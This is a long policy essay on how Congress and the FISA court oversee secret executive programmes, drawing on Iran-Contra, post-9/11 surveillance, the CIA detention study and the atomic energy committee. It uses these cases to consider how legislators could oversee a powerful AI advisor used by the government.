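In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling the intelligence committees. The mission failed, and the CIA's director briefed the committees afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* says most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the decision showed distrust. He proposed that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

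Congress adopted the idea that year. If a president decides that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit who sees a finding, it can go to only eight people, the Gang of Eight. They are the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The negotiators who drafted the 1991 law said they expected presidents to use this exception only for actions of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life.

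The 2010 changes were meant to stop a restricted briefing from becoming permanent. The president must now give the eight members written reasons for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both full committees or send the eight members a new statement of reasons. The law sets no limit on renewals, so a president can keep the restriction in place indefinitely by continuing to sign new statements.

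A president may also give nobody prior notice, but must then explain the delay and inform both full committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define.

When sensitive intelligence work is not covert action, agencies customarily brief an even smaller group, the four committee leaders sometimes called the Gang of Four. Neither the statute nor the committees' rules provide for this practice, but the committees have reportedly accepted it. Observers have described the briefings as oral and often cursory.

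### What a notified member can do

None of these members can veto an operation. The statute does not require the committees' approval, and Senator Howard Baker made sure that the 1980 law stated this explicitly.

A member can object in private, and the objection may have some influence. When Congress was considering the 1980 law, former CIA director William Colby testified that consulting legislators gives the executive "a sense of Congressional reaction" and helps it avoid a louder repudiation later. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the joint House and Senate inquiry into the Iran arms sales, quotes him with approval.

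Control over funding gives members stronger influence, though it works slowly. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund, which it can spend without asking Congress again. It must ask Congress to refill the fund each year, and members who dislike the operation can press their colleagues to refuse. But critics of Gang of Eight briefings complain that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with the rest of their committee. Such limits would make it hard to persuade colleagues to refuse the money, because the eight could not tell them what it was for.

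Even an open refusal by Congress may not stop a secret operation. In October 1984 Congress cut off all funds for military operations by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, then kept the war going with $34 million from other countries and $2.7 million from private donors. They ran it through a private organization called "the Enterprise", which had its own aircraft and Swiss bank accounts. When the press reported some of this in the summer of 1985, national security adviser Robert McFarlane assured congressional committees that his staff were obeying the law. The Iran-Contra committees called the operation an evasion of the Constitution's most basic check on executive action, the power of Congress to grant or deny money.

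### The Iran arms finding

That same summer, President Ronald Reagan approved Israeli sales of American-made missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. He signed no finding at the time and did not tell Congress. On 5 December 1985, after a further shipment, he signed a finding that approved it retroactively and gave trading arms for hostages as the only purpose. Contrary to normal practice, his staff made no copies and kept the original in a safe. John Poindexter, who had just succeeded McFarlane as national security adviser when Reagan signed the finding, destroyed it about a year later because he thought it would embarrass the president, as he later testified to the Iran-Contra committees.

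The drafts of the next finding show how officials came to leave Congress out. In January 1986 a CIA staff lawyer wrote a version with the usual instruction to report to the intelligence committees. Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel, put that instruction in brackets and wrote the opposite one above it to give the president a clear choice. Oliver North, the NSC aide running the operation, then showed Sporkin another draft that contained only the order not to report, according to the Iran-Contra committees. Reagan signed the final version on 17 January. It told the CIA's director to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until Reagan directed otherwise. The Los Angeles Times published the finding in *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987).

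Later in 1986 that director, William Casey, signed an agreement promising leaders of the Senate committee prior notice whenever the government was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time in an ongoing operation. The Congressional Research Service (2006) says the two sides reportedly reached this agreement several months after Reagan had signed the secret finding, so Casey was already under orders not to give such notice when he negotiated with the senators.

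Congress learned of the sales on 3 November 1986, when the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* reported them, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022). By then Iran had received about 2,000 anti-tank missiles, three hostages had come home, and North had sent part of the profits to the contras. The secretaries of state and defense had opposed the sales. The Iran-Contra committees concluded that the White House did not tell Congress because it expected objections, and that it might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it. If they were right, the duty to notify could have stopped the sales even without a veto, because the president would have had to defend a bad plan to someone outside his staff.

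### A senator's letter about surveillance

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without going to the FISA court. The programme also collected telephone and internet records in bulk. The administration began briefing the leaders of the intelligence committees that month, but for the next four years it told very few other members.

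Jay Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in 2003. On 17 July, after a briefing, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to fully evaluate the activities, "much less endorse" them. He added that the briefing had reminded him of a Pentagon data-mining project run by the same John Poindexter. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices and released it in December 2005, after *The New York Times* exposed the programme.

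Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, criticised Rockefeller, saying that senators have considerable tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller could indeed have demanded another meeting or fought over the budget. But he first had to decide whether to fight the programme, and he did not understand it well enough to do so.

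Justice Department lawyers also had doubts, and in March 2004 they refused to certify that part of the programme was lawful. Senior officials prepared to resign until Bush agreed to changes. Those lawyers had access to the earlier legal opinions and to people who could explain the technology.

The administration may also have been wrong to brief only the Gang of Eight. Dennis Blair told the Senate in 2009, before he became director of national intelligence, that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention programme was a covert action. According to a post by the Federation of American Scientists, this meant that briefings limited to the Gang of Eight were inappropriate for both, though Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had given a different account.

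### The detention programme and the committee's computers

President Bush gave the CIA authority to capture and detain terrorism suspects in September 2001. In August 2002, CIA officers repeatedly subjected a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The agency first described its harsh methods to the leaders of the intelligence committees the next month, after it had started using them. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, later said the briefers told her that waterboarding was legal but not that anyone had used it. Her account conflicted with the CIA's records, and no neutral record existed to settle the matter.

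Most other committee members heard about the interrogations on 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 prisoners whom Senate investigators later identified had entered CIA custody.

In December 2007 the press revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate committee looked into it and in 2009 began a full study, for which its staff reviewed more than six million pages. The summary published in December 2014 concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. For instance, the agency had understated the number of prisoners it held, saying there were fewer than 100. The CIA admitted serious failings but denied that it had systematically misled anyone. Republicans on the committee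 objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers. That is a fair criticism of the method, though the paper record was very large.

The committee's investigators had to read the files in a building leased by the CIA, on computers the agency supplied. The agency promised to stay out of the committee's part of the network. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents that the agency had already handed over. The investigators later found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported many of their own criticisms. In January 2014 CIA personnel searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the investigators had got the drafts.

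Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March that the search might have violated the Constitution. John Brennan, the CIA's director, publicly dismissed the accusation. That July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. A review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment. Meanwhile, the CIA's acting general counsel had asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. The department declined to prosecute anyone.

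The study shows that a legislature can reconstruct a secret programme if it has years to do so and the documents survive. It also suggests that whoever holds an AI advisor should not control its records or the room where examiners read them.

### The phone records

From 2006 the NSA collected records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls under orders from the FISA court. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on a section of the Patriot Act that Congress had to renew periodically, so the executive had a reason to keep legislators informed.

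The executive branch informed Congress better than in the earlier cases. In December 2009, before one renewal vote, the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a short classified paper and agreed that every member of Congress could read it in a secure room. The paper made clear that the collection covered calls made entirely within the United States. The department sent an updated version in February 2011. The Senate committee told all senators about it, but the House committee held briefings instead of passing the offer on to the whole House. Many representatives first elected in November 2010 voted on renewal in May 2011 without having seen either paper.

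A briefing helps only a member who knows what to ask. Justin Amash, a Republican representative, compared the briefings to a game of twenty questions. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, understood the programme but could not say how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act. He could only warn, in 2011, that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out.

On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question a day earlier and offered him a chance to correct his answer afterwards, but he did not correct it. In June, documents leaked by Edward Snowden proved the answer false. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, who first said he had replied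 in the "least untruthful" way he could, then apologized to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" statement, and later said he had been thinking of a different programme.

Wyden and others on the committee knew Clapper's answer was wrong as he gave it. They had the information that Rockefeller had lacked, but secrecy rules prevented them from correcting the record in public. The NSA's director then defended the programme by saying that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots, but under questioning that October he conceded that the phone records had been decisive in only one or two cases.

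A similar dispute is going on now. In October 2026, two Democratic senators accused the Trump administration of illegally withholding a secret court's ruling on a surveillance programme while pressing Congress to renew the programme, according to a WIRED story excerpted in *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* (qcp, 2026). Their party won both chambers the following week. Days later, *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about what it called an "assault on the intelligence community".

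### Does the executive's defence hold up?

Carter's rescue mission is the best case for withholding notice. A leak could have killed the rescuers, the operation was short, and the committees heard about it soon afterwards. Reagan gave a similar reason for secrecy about the Iran arms sales. He told reporters that because of the risk to people, only officials who needed to know had received the information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Text* (1986). Republicans on the Iran inquiry, including then-Congressman Cheney, complained in their minority report of leaks from both Congress and the executive branch (copy at the National Security Archive).

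The majority found no evidence that telling Congress would have endangered the hostages. It noted that the intelligence committees often held secrets on which American lives depended. The White House had shared the plan with Iranian and Israeli officials, private businessmen without security clearances, and an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie-detector tests. Fear of leaks is a good reason to limit who knows a secret, but in this case the president had let many people know while excluding his overseers in Congress.

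Speed is a weaker excuse, because the law already allows a president to act first in an emergency. The Iran operation lasted more than a year, and the warrantless surveillance went on for about four years before the public heard of it, so in both cases there was enough time to arrange a meeting with eight people.

Protecting sources is often a good reason to withhold an informant's name, since legislators can usually judge a policy without it. But in the detention case, the CIA kept most committee members from learning about the policy itself. Clapper's position was harder because describing the phone programme in public might have helped its targets avoid it, and even refusing to answer could have been a hint. Still, he could have offered to answer in a closed session.

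Presidents also make a constitutional argument. In December 1986, with the Iran scandal already in the newspapers, the Justice Department set it out in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). The opinion held that the Constitution gives the president broad authority over foreign affairs, so "timely" notice must mean notice once the president judges that it will not interfere with the operation's success. On this view, a fixed deadline would cripple operations that outlast it. The opinion states that it was written under urgent time pressure and that there was room for dispute.

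This reading lets the president decide when it is safe to tell the people who might object. The Iran-Contra committees replied that officials can find strong arguments for secrecy in every covert action, and that Congress most needs notice when the plan is suspect. In recommendations preserved at the Reagan Library, they proposed that Congress be told no later than 48 hours after a president approves a finding. In 1991 Congress banned retroactive findings and required written ones, but it kept the phrase "in a timely fashion". The 48-hour limit in today's law applies to putting the finding in writing, and a president could still claim much the same freedom to delay telling Congress.

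### A question is not an operation

The holder of an AI advisor might never need these arguments, because the law requires officials to report activities, and asking the advisor a question would usually only be preparation for an activity.

Congress would probably learn that the advisor existed if an intelligence agency ran it. With a few exceptions, such an agency can spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it, and an advisor would be expensive to build and hard for its managers to call insignificant. But the committees would not automatically learn what anyone asked it. The table applies current law to some plausible requests.

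| What the holder asks for | What happens next | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| A secret plan to sway a foreign election | The president approves it | Yes, through a finding, normally before it starts |
| The same plan | The president rejects it | Probably none |
| A way to break a foreign government's encryption | An agency reads the messages | Yes, if the agency considers the activity significant |
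| A way into a foreign military network | The armed forces attack it | Yes, usually to the defense committees and after the event |
| Tactics for a trade negotiation | Diplomats use them | None under these sections |
| Ways to divide the opposition at home | White House staff follow the advice | None under these sections |

In the first case, the committees would see the president's decision but not necessarily the conversation behind it. A finding must name the agencies taking part, but it need not include the source of the idea or the options the advisor warned against. The committees could request the transcript, since agencies must supply material concerning a covert action at either committee's request. But they would have to know the transcript existed, and the executive might still claim it was too sensitive to share.

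The agency's own judgment would matter most for encryption. A mathematical breakthrough that let the agency read a rival's messages would fit the directive's example of a new collection technique, but the agency could still describe it as an improvement to an existing programme, or brief only the four committee leaders. A member without mathematical training would then be in the same position as Rockefeller, but with a subject that is harder to understand.

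Who holds the advisor also matters. The law covers every part of the government involved in intelligence activities, but the U.S. Code (2015) defines those activities only as including covert actions and financial intelligence. If White House aides used the advisor to plan legislation or prepare for a court case, they could plausibly say they were not engaged in intelligence. The NSC staff who ran the contra war similarly argued that the ban on funding by intelligence agencies did not apply to them.

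There are good reasons not to report every question to Congress. Officials need to explore bad options in order to reject them, and they may stop asking honest questions if political opponents will read each one. Agencies do not send Congress every analyst's memo either. A duty to report certain questions would require a new statute, and Congress would have to decide which questions were important enough to report despite the loss of candour.

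The domestic case is the most troubling. Congress prohibited covert action intended to influence American politics, but it defined covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad. A president who asked how to weaken the opposition at home, and then used ordinary speeches, appointments and budget decisions to do it, would not be carrying out a covert action. If an intelligence agency broke the law while helping, the president who gave the order would also be the one required to report it to the committees.

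## The powers, expertise and incentives of the intelligence committees

Telling Congress about a secret programme achieves little unless someone there is able and willing to act on the information. The Senate and House intelligence committees are mainly responsible for doing so. They have considerable legal powers but have rarely used the strongest ones, partly because their members know less than the agencies do and partly because intelligence oversight wins few votes.

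### Money, subpoenas, nominees and deadlines

Each year the committees write an intelligence authorization bill, which sets spending limits for the agencies and adds new rules. For 2027 the administration asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the government's two intelligence budgets. Nearly all the detail is in a classified schedule, which has the force of law according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. But Congress passed no authorization bill between December 2004 and October 2010, and the agencies kept operating because its spending bills included a sentence that treated their work as authorized.

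The committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Committees therefore usually negotiate, as Frank Church did.

Since 2004 the Senate committee has reviewed the president's civilian nominees for senior intelligence posts, and it can delay a hearing or recommend rejection. The House has no vote on nominees. Both chambers can put an expiry date on a surveillance law, so that the executive has to ask them to renew it.

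### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate committee in 1976, allows the committee to publish classified information that the president wants to keep secret. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) describes the procedure in section 8. The committee first votes that publication would serve the public interest. It consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the president, who has five days to object. The president must object personally and in writing, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

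If the president does not object, the committee may publish the information. If the president objects, the committee or the two party leaders may choose to refer the dispute to the full Senate. If they do, the Senate debates in closed session and votes in public within nine days, without revealing the information. It can approve publication, refuse it, or send the decision back to the committee.

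As of August 2014, the full Senate had apparently never held such a vote. A year earlier, the Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had never used the provision. Ron Wyden, who had spent two years hinting at the secret phone records programme, told the reporter he didn't know section 8 existed, and neither did his Republican colleague Tom Coburn. Kate Martin, a civil liberties advocate, thought the power useful as a bargaining tool, since agencies may release more if the committee could publish without their agreement, but senators can only use it that way if they know about it.

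The same article describes a time when the committee itself chose secrecy. In July 2003 Bob Graham, its former chairman, asked it to release more of a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, including a section on who had supported the hijackers in the United States. The committee's leaders, Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller, refused in September without holding a vote, citing testimony from intelligence officials that disclosure could harm counterterrorism. Two months earlier, Rockefeller had himself written to the vice president to complain that he could not evaluate what officials were telling him about surveillance. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House committee, told the newspaper that Congress had been "far too deferential to the president in letting him control the classification system".

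The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* describes a similar rule that lets the House committee bring classified material before the House. The committee used the rule in early 2018, apparently for the first time, when its Republican majority voted to publish a memo accusing the FBI of misleading the FISA court about a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Trump, whom the memo helped, did not object. When the committee then voted to publish the Democrats' reply, he blocked it at first and later allowed a redacted version.

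### Who controls the money

Congress divides control of spending between two sets of committees. Authorizing committees, such as the intelligence committees, decide what an agency may do and how much it may spend. Appropriations committees then provide the money. An agency that fails to persuade its authorizers can try to persuade the appropriators instead.

Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, argued that secrecy makes it particularly easy for intelligence agencies to keep programmes that their oversight committees oppose. If the armed services committees oppose an ordinary weapon, the disagreement is public and a senator can object on the floor. Few people can see a disagreement over a spy satellite. In 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller took the unusual step of telling the Senate that its intelligence committee had twice voted, with support from both parties,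 to cancel a wasteful programme, and that the appropriators had kept funding it. *The New York Times* reported that the programme was a satellite whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and which could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather.

The appropriators had little time to examine the intelligence budget. In 2010, the Senate's defense subcommittee, which handles intelligence money, had seven professional staff for $636 billion in spending, or about $91 billion per staff member. Kit Bond, then the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, told Zegart that the subcommittee usually dealt with the entire intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

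The 9/11 Commission recommended giving one committee the power both to authorize intelligence programs and to appropriate money for them. The Senate rejected the idea by 73 votes to 24. Every member of the Appropriations Committee voted against it except one, who also sat on the intelligence committee.

### Zegart's evidence

Zegart, a political scientist, wrote ten years after the September 11 attacks, when most critics blamed the Bush administration for withholding information from Congress. She thought Congress had also weakened itself. She interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and nearly all of them said oversight was bad and getting worse. She also compared the intelligence committees with other committees.

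| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Government Reform 91, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Banking 161, Commerce 241 |
| Senate members who served at least ten years, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| House members who served at least ten years, 1975–2008 | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |

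The bill counts are weak evidence, because the intelligence committees put most of their work into one large bill a year, while other committees receive hundreds of small bills that never advance. Hearing counts also leave out private briefings and phone calls. The tenure figures are stronger evidence. Most members of the House committee served four years or less, and Graham estimated that a senator needed about four years to learn the basics.

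Congress had caused much of this turnover by limiting how long members could serve on the intelligence committees. The usual justification was that long-serving members might grow too friendly with the agencies, but Congress has never set such limits for the armed services committees, where the same risk exists. The Senate abolished its limit after the 9/11 Commission's report, though the House still had one when Zegart wrote.

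She attributed the limits to electoral incentives. Farmers in Iowa reward a senator who understands crop subsidies, and they give the senator free information. No state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about intelligence, and committee members cannot tell their constituents about their secret work. Former CIA director Michael Hayden told her that a seat on the committee never gets anyone "a bridge built or a road paved". Committee term limits let members leave for a more rewarding post without seeming to shirk.

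Congress could have made up for this with expert staff. But the Senate intelligence committee's staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had for decades been unable to audit the CIA. A 2010 law let the director of national intelligence decide the office's role in intelligence, so an official it would help oversee controls its access.

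Zegart argues that oversight would probably not improve much even if the executive briefed Congress immediately and fully on everything, because members would still lack the expertise to ask good questions.

### The case that quiet oversight works

Officials sometimes drop a plan because they imagine having to defend it to a committee. Intelligence officers call this "the threat of the green felt table", after the tables at hearings. Zegart acknowledged that this oversight can be powerful even though it looks to outsiders as if none is taking place.

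There is some evidence that the intelligence committees can influence the agencies. In 1983 the press reported that the CIA had dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. A congressional staff member told Zegart that senators had opposed three satellite programmes over five years and that two were eventually cancelled, though only after running "longer than they should have". The Congressional Research Service credits the committees with a substantial part in laws that improved how the agencies work. It also reports the argument that overlapping committees let more members learn about secret programmes.

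Nobody can measure how many bad plans officials have dropped because they expected to have to defend them to the committee. This deterrent depends on officials believing that the committee will find out and that its members will object. An official who expects a conversation with an AI advisor to stay private has much less reason to fear the committee.

### Party loyalty

Officials also have less to fear if members of the president's party will defend them whatever they do. The House committee has become much more partisan since 2017. In 2018 its Republican majority planned to build a wall between the two parties' staff. The next year all nine Republicans on the committee called on its Democratic chairman, Adam Schiff, to resign. In 2023 a Republican Speaker removed Schiff from the committee, and in January 2025 another Republican Speaker replaced its Republican chairman, Mike Turner.

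The Senate committee has mostly remained cooperative, and its structure helps. Since 2004 the majority has held only one more regular seat than the minority, whatever its margin in the full Senate, and the minority's senior member serves as vice chair. In May 2026 the committee approved its annual bill by 14 votes to 3 (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Weeks later its leaders split over who should run the intelligence agencies.

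Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May, and Trump named Bill Pulte acting director. Pulte ran the agency that regulates housing finance and had no intelligence experience. He had also referred some of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Roll Call's *Days into his new job, Pulte raises eyebrows in Senate* (2026) describes how Democrats used the leverage they had by walking away from a deal to renew Section 702, a surveillance law that then lapsed.

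Trump had meanwhile nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director. On the morning of Clayton's hearing in June, Trump called it off because he wanted the Senate to confirm his choice for Clayton's old job first, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). Senators usually delay nominees to extract something from the president, but here the president used the tactic on the Senate. He could wait because he already had an acting director.

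Pulte reportedly began firing staff on his second working day. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, wrote to him that an acting official should not restructure the office, especially without consulting Congress. Warner also introduced a bill to have a Senate-confirmed deputy fill any future vacancy. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, called Pulte "an incompetent sycophant". Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, largely defended the cuts because he and many colleagues thought the office was too big.

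The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favour. Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026) reported that Pulte announced the same day that he had cut about 30% of the staff. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, an opinion piece by someone who helped write the 2004 law that created the office, had described Congress as "AWOL". That is a little unfair to the Democrats, who gave up a law that some of them supported. But the Senate's power to confirm a director had no effect on what Pulte did during his nearly six weeks as an unconfirmed one.

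### Congress and the atomic bomb

Congress has dealt before with a secret technology that few of its members understood. During the Second World War it funded the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, although hardly any members knew what the money was for. The War Department hid its requests in the budgets of several agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the four chairmen of the House and Senate appropriations and military affairs committees approved them. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million in funding after telling only a handful of colleagues.

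According to a memo by Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, when the department needed more money for the Manhattan Project, its officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee, in closed sessions and off the record. Patterson added that members had also heard a good deal about it from constituents, unsurprisingly, since the government had seized land in Tennessee for a plant and a town of about 75,000 people.

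Senator Harry Truman came close to finding out about the Manhattan Project while leading a committee that investigated waste in war spending. The Truman Library's *Oral History Interview* confirms that the committee had the power to issue subpoenas. But when Truman asked about the project's unexplained costs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman did not learn what the project was until he became president in April 1945.

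Truman had good reason to trust Stimson in the middle of a world war, and the secret was worth keeping. But he deferred to Stimson without any way to tell a justified secret from a wasteful one. Aftergood (2014) argues that the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. The project also led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, so keeping Congress out had not made the secret secure.

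### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After Hiroshima, legislators wanted more control. Truman, now president, backed a bill drafted by the War Department that would have created a powerful commission closely tied to the military. He privately withdrew his support when his staff noticed how little power the bill gave him to remove the commissioners. Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, proposed a civilian commission with a congressional committee to watch it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created both.

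The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, and at most five of each nine could belong to the same party. The Congressional Research Service calls it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. All bills on atomic energy, civilian or military, went to it. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has been able to write legislation. Its members could see restricted data that other committees could not. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used for the intelligence committees.

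The joint committee also had the expertise that Zegart found missing from intelligence oversight. Most committees at the time could hire four professional staff and six clerks, but the joint committee could hire as many experts as it thought necessary and set their pay. It usually had about twenty staff. It had no term limits, and senators could join without giving up another important post, so members rarely left. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell were among them. From 1951, three of its senators sat with the Senate appropriators when they considered atomic spending, though the House appropriators refused a similar arrangement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's strength came from personalities and circumstances as well as from the law.

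The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could be a demanding overseer. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit despite doubts among the commission's own safety advisers. Senator Clinton Anderson, who then chaired the committee, objected publicly, and the next year Congress required the advisers to publish their reports on new reactors.

The same 1957 law, which bears Anderson's name, also limited how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. By the 1970s critics accused the committee of promoting the technology it was supposed to oversee. Its admirers' praise supports the charge. They credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with almost every advance in civilian nuclear power. Stanford Libraries' *Joint Committee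 on Atomic Energy* also notes its significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy.

This required no corruption, because people who spend twenty years mastering a subject usually think it important. The committee's standing in Congress also rose with the size of the atomic programme and depended on its exclusive access to secrets, so it had little reason to want a smaller programme or better-informed colleagues. In 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring the members to report to both chambers every year, in open session and from unclassified material as far as possible, according to a White House (1974) memo. The House removed the committee's legislative powers in January 1977, and an act of the U.S. Congress (1977) abolished it that September.

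In 2004, the 9/11 Commission suggested the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), the Senate's historian said the committee had enough staff and authority, while a senior Republican aide said it "wasn't really that effective" and that a joint committee would weaken oversight of intelligence. Congress did not adopt the idea.

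### Could a committee follow the answers?

The atomic committee could hire people who understood reactors, but no committee could hire someone who understood everything a superhuman advisor produced. A mathematician with a clearance could still test a method it suggested for breaking a cipher. But members could not know whether a negotiating strategy it recommended was good until the negotiation ended, and perhaps not even then, so they would have to trust the officials who wanted to use it.

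Legislators should find it easier to judge why officials consulted the advisor, since the questions would be in ordinary language. A member could object to a question about how to divide the opposition without any training in mathematics. But many questions have both innocent and sinister uses. A request for a summary of every senator's debts could be part of an ethics review or a blackmail scheme. An official could also split a bad plan into twenty requests that each look routine.

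The committee would also struggle with the volume of exchanges. If officials asked the AI advisor 10,000 questions a day, each member of a 34-person staff would have to read nearly 300 exchanges daily on top of their other work. The committee would need software to choose what to read, and it would have to trust that software.

Members might not want to look very closely anyway. Both parties already see AI partly as a contest with rival states. When the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced its latest annual bill, its chairman, Rick Crawford, promised rigorous oversight and a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". In the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), Himes praised the previous year's bill for helping the agencies compete by encouraging them to adopt AI. Federal News Network's *AI, audits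 and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the new House bill would create a chief AI officer for the agencies and give their inspector general new powers. Senator Kelly's office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* says the Senate's version includes measures on transparency in the agencies' use of AI, including in decisions that could kill people.

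These aims can conflict. Members risk blame if they slow down the advisor and a rival gets ahead, but they will probably face no consequences for overlooking an abuse. The atomic committee faced a similar choice after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and McMahon pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

Opposition members of Congress would have a stronger incentive to learn what officials were asking the advisor than they had to oversee reactors or satellites, because a president could use the advisor against them personally. Members of the president's party might instead benefit from its answers. Because the majority party chairs the committees and controls most of their subpoenas, scrutiny would probably be strongest when the opposition held at least one chamber. It would probably be weakest when the president's party held both, which is also when a president who wanted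 to misuse the advisor would face the fewest other obstacles.

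## How the FISA court authorizes and polices secret surveillance

Members of an intelligence committee can object to a secret programme, but a judge of the FISA court can refuse to let it begin. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven members from among federal trial judges, who serve for up to seven years while continuing their regular court work. Their life tenure as federal judges means they don't depend on voters or a party, but they do depend on the agencies for nearly everything they know about the surveillance they approve.

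### One target at a time

Suppose the FBI suspects that a businessman in Chicago works for a foreign intelligence service, and it wants to read his email. Its agents draft an application, and the attorney general must approve it before it goes to the FISA court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target and give, under oath, the facts that make the government think he is an agent of a foreign power and uses the email account. It must also describe the information sought, the types of communication involved, how long the surveillance will last, and how officials will limit what they collect about Americans.

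The judge must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact, for both of those beliefs. Police need probable cause about a crime to get an ordinary search warrant, but the FISA court's test concerns the target's ties to a foreign government, terrorist group or similar body. If the target is American, the government generally needs evidence that he is knowingly involved in something like spying or terrorism. The judge may not rely solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

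The process is ex parte, so the target has no lawyer there, since telling him about the surveillance would defeat its purpose. Government lawyers usually send the court a draft application about a week ahead. The court's legal staff look for gaps, call the government with questions, and write an analysis for the judge, who can approve the request, ask for more information or hold a hearing. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, described this process to senators after the Snowden leaks in letters including *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013). In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply within seven days. An order against an American lasts at most 90 days, after which the government must apply again.

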